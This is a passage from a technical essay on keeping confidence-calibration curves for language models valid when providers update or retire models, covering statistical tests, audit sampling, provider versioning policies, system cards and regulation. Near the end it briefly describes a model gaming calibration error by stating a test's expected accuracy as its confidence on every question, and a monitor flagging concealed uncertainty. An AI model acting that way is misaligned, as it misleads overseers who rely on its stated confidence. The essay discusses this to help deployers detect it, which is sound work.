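This bet loses money if the model has improved. To detect changes in either direction, the deployer can put half the stake on a lower rate and half on a higher one, and the combined bet is still fair. The deployer may also use earlier outcomes to choose $q$, provided $q$ is fixed before the next answer is marked. Henzi and colleagues choose it with isotonic regression. In simulations, the practical version of their test missed more miscalibration than the classical Hosmer-Lemeshow test, which sorts predictions into groups.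 But the classical test's results depended heavily on the grouping. On one set of credit-card predictions, different groupings gave p-values (the chance of a result at least that extreme if the predictions were calibrated) from 0 to 0.91.

The curve must never give exactly 0% or 100%, because a single contrary outcome would make the stake infinite. The test also treats the curve's value as exact, but a curve fitted on 200 answers will be a few points off. A bet that runs long enough will eventually raise an alarm over that small error, even if the model hasn't changed. The deployer can avoid such alarms by betting against the lowest acceptable accuracy, such as 65%, instead of the curve's own 70%.

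### Curves that update as outcomes arrive

A deployer can also adjust the curve continuously. Gupta and Ramdas (2023), in *Online Platt Scaling with Calibeating*, start from an ordinary Platt curve and change its slope and offset a little after each outcome. They prove that the total log loss can't exceed that of the best fixed Platt curve, chosen with hindsight, by more than a slowly growing amount. For one version of the method, that amount after $T$ answers is

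$$22\,B\ln(BT),$$

where $B$ limits the size of the slope and offset in the comparison and must be at least 1. With $B = 1$, it averages 0.15 per answer after 1,000 answers and 0.02 after 10,000. Since stating 50% every time costs only 0.69 per answer, the guarantee is loose for the first thousand or so.

The method's guarantee requires confidence between 1% and 99%, so a stated 100% has to be lowered to 99%. The guarantee also compares the method only with the best single fixed curve. If an update changes the right correction halfway through, that curve is a compromise between the old and new corrections, and matching it may not be good enough. The method did better in experiments than this might suggest. In one simulation, a classifier's predictions gradually became the opposite of the truth, and the method learned to reverse them.

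Gupta and Ramdas add a step, called calibeating, for cases that no Platt curve fits. It groups the corrected values, for instance into ranges of ten percentage points, and replaces each value with the past success rate of its group. If answers corrected to between 70% and 80% have been right 85% of the time, the next answer in that range gets a confidence of 85%.

A simpler method, which also did well in the same experiments, refits the curve to all past outcomes after about every hundred answers. But it can be slow to adapt to a sudden update. If 1,000 old answers were 70% right and 100 new ones were 60% right, the combined estimate is still 69%. When a deployer knows that the model has changed, it is better to start again with only the new version's outcomes than to wait for them to outweigh the old ones.

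### When reviewers mark only some answers

Online Platt scaling assumes that the outcome of every answer becomes known. In a service that uses confidence to decide what to check, reviewers mark only the answers sent to them. Suppose the curve corrects a stated confidence of 95% to 85%, and the overseer accepts anything above 80% without review. Nobody marks the answers at 95%, so their accuracy could fall to 60% without affecting the reviewers' marks. An online curve would still be fitted to answers with lower confidence and would extrapolate from them to 95%.

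Complaints give a biased sample of accepted answers. If 850 of 1,000 accepted answers are right and users dispute 60, of which 45 are wrong, only 25% of the disputed answers are right, compared with 85% of all accepted answers. A curve fitted on the disputed answers would be far too low. The e-value test and the sample sizes above are also vulnerable to this bias, because they assume that the marked answers at a confidence level are typical of all answers at that level.

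The remedy is to mark a random sample of accepted answers. If the service accepts 2,000 answers a week at 95% confidence and reviewers mark a random 5% of them, they mark 100 a week. Noticing a fall in accuracy from a known 70% to 60% requires 172 marked answers, which takes less than two weeks.

When the deployer combines these marks with those from ordinary review, each audited answer should count 20 times, because it represents 20 accepted ones. Suppose reviewers find errors in 15 of the 100 audited answers and in 200 of the 500 others they checked because of low confidence. The estimated total is 15 × 20 + 200 = 500 errors in 2,500 answers, or 20%. Without the weights, the error rate would appear to be 36%.

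### A procedure for updates

1. Request a dated snapshot instead of an alias. Run a fixed-prompt test every day as well, since the provider can still change how it runs the snapshot.

2. Keep a private audit set of several hundred questions from the service's own traffic, with reference answers. If the questions become public, a later model may have trained on them. Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, recommend testing each update on both a permanent set and a fresh one. The permanent set allows a direct comparison between versions, and the fresh one shows whether the old questions still resemble what users ask.

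3. Rerun the audit set whenever the model, prompt or settings change, and after any alarm. Compare accuracy at the main confidence levels for each kind of question. Abbas and colleagues also count how often the system's decision changes. If 60 of 400 questions move from "accept" to "check" or the reverse, the figure is 15%, and someone should look at those 60. This count misses an answer that changes from right to wrong while the overseer accepts it both times, so it can't replace marking.

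4. Until a new curve passes, stay on the old snapshot if the provider still offers it. Otherwise, send more answers to reviewers, including some at the highest confidence levels. If reviewers can't check them all, choose at random within each level so that the marks can also be used to fit the new curve.

5. Test the new curve on marked answers that played no part in fitting it. It passes if its Brier score is at least as good as the old curve's and the error rate among accepted answers is within the service's limit, with the Clopper-Pearson bound as the stricter standard.

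6. Store the snapshot, settings, curve and threshold in force with every answer. If the deployer later discovers that a curve had been wrong for three weeks, this record identifies the answers that the overseer accepted because of it, so that reviewers can go back and check them.

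## Who is responsible for keeping the curve valid?

The deployer ends up responsible for keeping a correction curve valid, even though only the provider knows exactly when the model changed. Providers promise notice before they retire a model, and some promise not to alter a named version, but their published policies don't include testing the model's stated confidence after a change. The rules that come closest to requiring this cover high-risk uses in the EU, and medical devices and banks in the US. They call for performance checks but mostly let companies choose the measures. A dated notice of each change, with results for the old and new versions on the same questions, would help deployers more than a curve published by the provider.

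### What each side knows

A provider knows when and how it changed a model, and can run the old and new versions side by side before release. But it rarely learns whether an answer was right. For example, if an insurer uses a model to judge whether claim forms are complete, the outcomes appear in the insurer's records weeks later. The insurer also writes the prompt and sets the threshold for review, so the provider can't fit the curve for the insurer.

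The deployer has the outcomes but may not know what caused them. Suppose that, on one task, accuracy on answers given with 95% confidence falls from 90% to 80%. If the provider changed the model, the curves for all the deployer's tasks are suspect. If users have started asking harder questions, only this curve needs refitting. A deployer with four tasks in two languages and 200 marked answers per curve would have to mark 1,600 new answers in the first case and 200 in the second. Testing the model with fixed prompts can help separate the two causes, but a note from the provider would settle the question sooner.

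Deployers often get a model through a cloud company instead of directly from its developer. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, Amazon sets its own retirement dates for Claude on Bedrock, and Google does the same for the version of Claude it manages on its own cloud, so deployers using these services have to follow the cloud company's schedule.

### What providers promise about versions

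Anthropic makes the firmest promise, committing in *Model IDs and versioning* to keep the weights (the model's parameters) and configuration behind a model ID unchanged. Since the Claude 4.6 generation, this promise has covered names without a date, such as claude-sonnet-4-6. The similar-looking claude-sonnet-4-5 was an alias for the newest dated snapshot. In 2025, Anthropic typically moved its aliases within a week of releasing a new snapshot, according to its *Models overview*. A deployer therefore can't tell a snapshot from an alias by whether the name contains a date.

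The promise doesn't cover the request router, safety classifiers or sampling logic, which Anthropic can still change. Anthropic acknowledges that this occasionally produces minor differences in behavior, but it doesn't commit to announcing the changes.

Google is more cautious, saying only that its stable Gemini models "usually don't change". It also offers aliases such as gemini-flash-latest, which it points to a new model at every release. It promises two weeks' notice by email, but only for "breaking changes", a limit it didn't set in an earlier 2026 version of the same guide. A change in calibration doesn't stop software from running, so it probably wouldn't count as breaking.

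OpenAI puts dates in the names of many model snapshots, but it also updates models under an existing name. In May 2026, for example, it announced an update to GPT-5.5 Instant in both ChatGPT and the API.

The providers also differ in how long they give deployers to replace a model:

| Provider | Minimum notice before retirement | Earliest retirement date |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months; 3 months for specialized variants; sometimes 2 weeks for previews | No minimum lifetime in the policy |
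| Anthropic | 60 days for public models | About a year after release, marked as tentative |
| Google | 2 weeks for previews | No minimum lifetime in the guide |

Microsoft, which resells OpenAI's models, had a similar arrangement in 2025. When it launched a generally available model, it set the earliest retirement date 365 days later, and it gave at least 60 days' notice before retiring the model.

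In its policy, OpenAI promises six months' notice before it shuts down generally available models, unless safety or compliance requires a faster timeline. But on October 14, 2026, it gave three months' notice that it would shut down GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on January 14, 2027. OpenAI gives no reason in the schedule for the shorter notice.

Whether the notice is long enough depends on how many curves the deployer has to refit. The 24 curves in the earlier example needed 4,800 marked answers. Refitting all 24 would mean marking about 26 answers a day over six months, 80 a day over 60 days, or 343 a day over two weeks. A deployer using a preview model would probably have to send most answers to reviewers during the switch.

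When a provider retires a model, the replacement it recommends may be very different. OpenAI directs users of GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini to the same model, GPT-6 Luna, so one curve that nobody has fitted yet would replace four. OpenAI advises customers to run representative requests on both the old and new models and compare "outputs, latency, and cost". Anthropic recommends thorough testing well before the retirement date. Neither company's advice mentions confidence, though a deployer could add it to the same test.

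Some changes make it harder for deployers to check a model. Claude models from version 4.7 onward reject any sampling temperature other than the default, so deployers can't use the low-temperature test for near-tied tokens on them. OpenAI scheduled its evaluation tools for shutdown on November 30, 2026. Deployers should keep their audit questions and marked answers on systems they control.

Release notes are useful mainly for finding out what was released and when. For example, the early November 2026 entries in OpenAI's *Changelog* announce a cybersecurity model, two image models and outbound phone calls. A deployer can't learn from such notes how often a new model's answers are correct when its stated confidence is 95%.

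### What system cards report

Developers publish system cards, which are safety and performance reports, with their major models. These cover wrong answers at length but include little about stated confidence. For the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI tested the model on conversations in which users of earlier models had flagged a factual error. It measured how often Astra made any error and how often it repeated the flagged one. Neither measure uses the model's confidence. OpenAI also warns that the error rates are much higher than in ordinary use because it selected conversations prone to errors.

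Another test in the card comes closer. OpenAI reran 54,218 internal coding tasks and had a monitor flag misbehavior, including concealed uncertainty. It raised low-severity flags on 13.62% of tasks for Astra and 19.46% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But these flags cover many kinds of misbehavior, and flagging a model for sounding too sure can't replace comparing its stated confidence with outcomes.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 counts right, wrong and withheld answers to factual questions. Mythos 5.1 withheld fewer answers than Mythos 5 and gave more right and more wrong ones, and its net score was slightly lower. The card's section on honesty also covers self-recognition bias and copied answers, but it has no heading for calibration. Google's guide to its Gemini models describes their speed, cost and uses but gives no calibration figures.

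A deployer can still use counts of right and wrong answers to see that a curve may fail. In its 2025 system card for o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI reported results on PersonQA, a set of questions about people. o1 answered 47% correctly and 16% falsely, while o3 answered 59% correctly and 33% falsely. If these are shares of all the questions, as the figures for another test in the card suggest, o1 was right on 75% of the questions it answered and o3 on 64%. Had both models stated 95% confidence in every answer, o1's curve would have overstated o3's accuracy by about ten points, even though o3 got more questions right.

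If providers start to report calibration, they will need to identify versions more carefully. OpenAI warns in the Astra card that scores for older models may come from later versions than the ones it tested at launch. It also advises against comparing scores directly with those in earlier cards, because its tests and graders change. A deployer couldn't match a calibration figure reported this way to a particular snapshot. Calibration figures will also sometimes be wrong. OpenAI corrected Astra's scores on a health test 19 days after publishing the card, because it had misconfigured the test.

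### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act sets the most detailed duties, but those for high-risk systems don't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus amendment postponed them to December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover.

The Act uses "provider" differently from this discussion. A company that sells a hiring tool built on a rented model is the tool's provider, and the company that uses it to choose staff is the deployer. The developer of the underlying model is a supplier. Article 25 requires the tool's provider and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access that the provider needs in order to comply with the Act. A tool maker could use that agreement to demand notice of model changes.

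| Duty for high-risk systems | What the Act requires | Does it reach calibration? |
|---|---|---|
| Declared accuracy (Article 15) | The instructions for use state the system's accuracy and the measures behind it | Only if the provider includes a calibration measure |
| Human oversight (Article 14) | Overseers can interpret the output correctly and stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much | Indirectly, if the system shows a confidence number |
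| Monitoring (Articles 26 and 72) | The deployer monitors the system in use, and the provider analyzes its performance throughout its lifetime | Only if they record confidence and outcomes |
| Substantial modification (Articles 3 and 43) | The provider repeats the conformity assessment, the check that the system meets the Act's requirements | Only if the change affects compliance or the system's purpose |

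The strongest legal argument for a correction curve is the human oversight duty in Article 14. If a system is right only 70% of the time when it displays 95% confidence, it's hard to argue that an overseer can interpret its output correctly. But Article 14 doesn't set a maximum acceptable gap between confidence and accuracy or specify how to measure it.

A model update counts as a substantial modification if the provider didn't plan for it in the original assessment and it affects compliance or changes the system's intended purpose. Suppose a tool's instructions declare an accuracy of 78%, and its overall accuracy stays the same after an update. Its accuracy when it states 95% confidence could still have fallen from 90% to 80%, because it now states that level more often. Since the declared figure would still be correct, the provider might conclude that no new assessment was needed, even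 though the curve had changed. A provider that declares accuracy at each confidence level would find the drop.

Developers of general-purpose models, including large language models, have had separate duties since August 2025. Article 53 requires them to keep up-to-date documentation for companies that build on their models. The documentation must include the number of parameters, but it need not include a calibration measure.

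### Medical devices and banks

Under section 515C of the US Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, a medical device maker can get some changes approved in advance by submitting a predetermined change control plan. In its guidance, the Food and Drug Administration asks for a description of the planned changes, a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them, and an assessment of their risks and benefits. Once the plan is approved, the maker can release changes that follow it without a new submission, but still needs one for any change outside the plan that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness.

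Of the rules discussed here, this one fits a correction curve best, because the plan sets the test and the passing score before the change happens. For instance, a plan could require that a device be right on 85% to 95% of the new test cases where it displays 90% confidence. But the guidance doesn't require such a test for every device, and the maker would have to propose it.

A maker that rents its model can't describe in advance what the model's developer will change. It also depends on the old version staying available. For the most common kind of submission, the agency aims to decide within 90 days, counting only its own review time. That is longer than the 60 days' notice that Anthropic guarantees before retiring a model.

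SR 11-7, the 2011 guidance on model risk for US banks, set out almost exactly what is needed to keep a curve valid. It called for banks to compare a model's outputs with what happened (outcomes analysis) and to validate the model after material changes. Banks that bought a model were to check it against their own outcomes and have a plan in case the seller withdrew it. A bank that followed this guidance and used a model's stated confidence to make decisions would have had good reason to test that confidence.

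The banking agencies replaced that guidance in April 2026, and the new version doesn't cover generative AI or AI agents. A bank can still apply the old principles to a language model, and it would be sensible to do so.

### State laws on frontier models

California, New York and Illinois have laws for developers of the most capable models, but none requires calibration results. The laws mainly concern catastrophic harm, which California's defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A ten-point error in an insurer's calibration curve falls far outside that definition.

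Since January 2026, California law has required developers to publish a transparency report when they release a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one. The report covers matters such as the model's intended uses and restrictions, and the largest developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk. According to its *System Card* for Fable 5.1, Anthropic has one compliance framework for both this law and the EU's code of practice on general-purpose models.

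New York's law takes effect in January 2027 and requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028. Legislators could add calibration results to California's report or Illinois's audit without creating a new procedure, but a yearly audit alone would be too infrequent to keep a curve valid.

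### Should providers publish correction curves?

A provider could fit a curve for each model and publish it to give deployers a starting point. The main objection is that the provider would fit it on a different task from the deployer's. Qwen2.5-7B's confidence, for instance, needed almost no correction on Shen's science questions but a large one on TruthfulQA, so a curve published for the science questions would have misled deployers on TruthfulQA.

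The deployer's prompt adds to the mismatch. In *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026) had language models label business texts and found that small choices, such as the phrasing of the prompt or the choice of model, could shift results by 12 to 85 percentage points. Their figures don't measure confidence, but a curve depends on accuracy as well as confidence.

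One reply is that deployers could use the published curve only as a starting point for partial pooling. The formula for partial pooling shows how much that is worth. If the success rate $p$ at some confidence level typically differs by $\tau$ between the provider's task and the deployer's, the published value is as informative as

$$n_0 = \frac{p(1-p)}{\tau^2}$$

of the deployer's own marked answers. With a success rate of 70% and a typical difference of 20 points, which is realistic given how much Shen's models varied between question sets, that is 0.21/0.04, or about five answers. A deployer can mark five answers in minutes. The published curve is worth more if the provider offers several for clearly described tasks and the deployer's task closely resembles one of them. With a typical difference of 5 points, it would be worth 84 answers.

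An official curve could also give false assurance, because some deployers would treat it as a guarantee and skip their own marking. A provider could reduce this risk by publishing curves for very different tasks side by side, so that readers can see how much they differ.

### Change notices with calibration results

A change notice is more useful because deployers can use the difference between two versions to decide when to retest. The provider would run both versions on the same questions with the same prompt, then publish the results and the date of the change. A single figure isn't enough to describe a change like the one in the earlier example, where the more accurate version also stated 95% far more often.

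| Measure | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 70.0% | 77.8% |
| Brier score | 0.191 | 0.181 |
| ECE | 0.125 | 0.147 |
| AUROC | 0.74 | 0.61 |
| Errors among 1,000 answers, stated at 95% | 50 | 162 |

A deployer who accepts every answer at 95% confidence would let through more than three times as many errors, but a notice that gave only accuracy and the Brier score would make the change look like an improvement. The provider should instead publish the number of answers at each confidence level and how many were right. Anyone can calculate all five measures from those counts.

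The deployer can't use the notice to correct the curve. If accuracy at 95% confidence fell by eight points on the provider's questions, it may have fallen by two or twenty on the deployer's. But the deployer would know to send more answers to reviewers until the new marks came in.

Cost is a weak objection to one standard test per release. Providers already run their models on thousands of questions with known answers, and asking for a confidence adds only a line to the prompt. The test would need a separate run, because asking for a confidence can change how a model answers. Detecting a fall in accuracy from 70% to 65% at one confidence level takes roughly 1,400 answers per version, far fewer than providers already collect. Cost becomes a serious objection if the test must cover every language, prompt and level of reasoning effort. Three languages, three prompts and four effort levels would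 require 36 runs, so a provider could reasonably test only the default settings and leave the rest to deployers.

Providers already have ways to deliver such a notice. OpenAI includes a shutdown date in the information that software can request about a model. It could add the date the model was last updated there, and a deployer's software could stop applying a curve as soon as that date changed.

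### Fixed lifetimes and urgent fixes

Anthropic and Microsoft already set dates before which they don't expect to retire a model. If those dates were guaranteed, a deployer could average the work of marking over a known minimum period of use. The 4,800 answers in the earlier example come to 400 a month if the model lasts a year and 800 if it lasts six months.

The guarantee is less useful than it seems because it runs from the model's release, so a deployer who adopts a model nine months later has only three guaranteed months left. Extra capacity costs money, and Anthropic says it retires old models because it needs capacity for new ones. Deployers would probably benefit more from a period when the old and new versions are both available than from a longer total lifetime, since comparing the two on the same questions takes less marking.

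Security is the best argument against promising that nothing will change. A provider that discovers a way around its safeguards can't wait 60 days to close it. In June 2026, Anthropic revised the safeguards for Claude Fable 5 soon after its release, according to a changelog entry dated two days after the first version of the model's *System Card*. OpenAI also allows itself to give shorter notice where safety requires it.

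Urgent fixes leave no time for advance notice, but the provider can still publish the date of the change the same day and add calibration results a week later. Attackers would learn little from the date alone, since anyone can easily detect many changes by comparing the model's replies. Providers could leave out what they changed, but a deployer would then have to retest everything instead of only the affected tasks.

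### Independent tests at each release

An outside tester would have less reason than the provider to choose questions that make the model look good. Scale Labs publishes calibration errors for many models on Humanity's Last Exam, and ffrench-Constant and colleagues tested three companies' models with one prompt. Neither set of results covers changes made to a model after its release, so a tester would have to repeat the test on a schedule.

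Public questions are easy to game because a developer can train on them, deliberately or by accident, and a model with web access may find the answers. Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 includes a blocklist for Humanity's Last Exam, presumably for that reason. A model can also give its expected accuracy on a familiar test as its confidence for every question, which brings its ECE near zero without it knowing any more answers. Publishing the full counts would expose this.

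Private questions prevent most of this, but outsiders can't inspect them for errors, and the tester still has to send them to the provider's servers. A tester could publish a fraction of the questions each year and replace them with new ones, so that others could check the quality of the test while most of it stayed secret.

Independent testers also depend on providers for access. In September 2026, Google limited its Gemini 2.5 models to customers who already used them, so a new tester couldn't measure them as a baseline. Anthropic acknowledges that retiring models takes them away from researchers who are comparing versions. Testers should store every reply with its stated confidence, because they may not be able to query the old model again.
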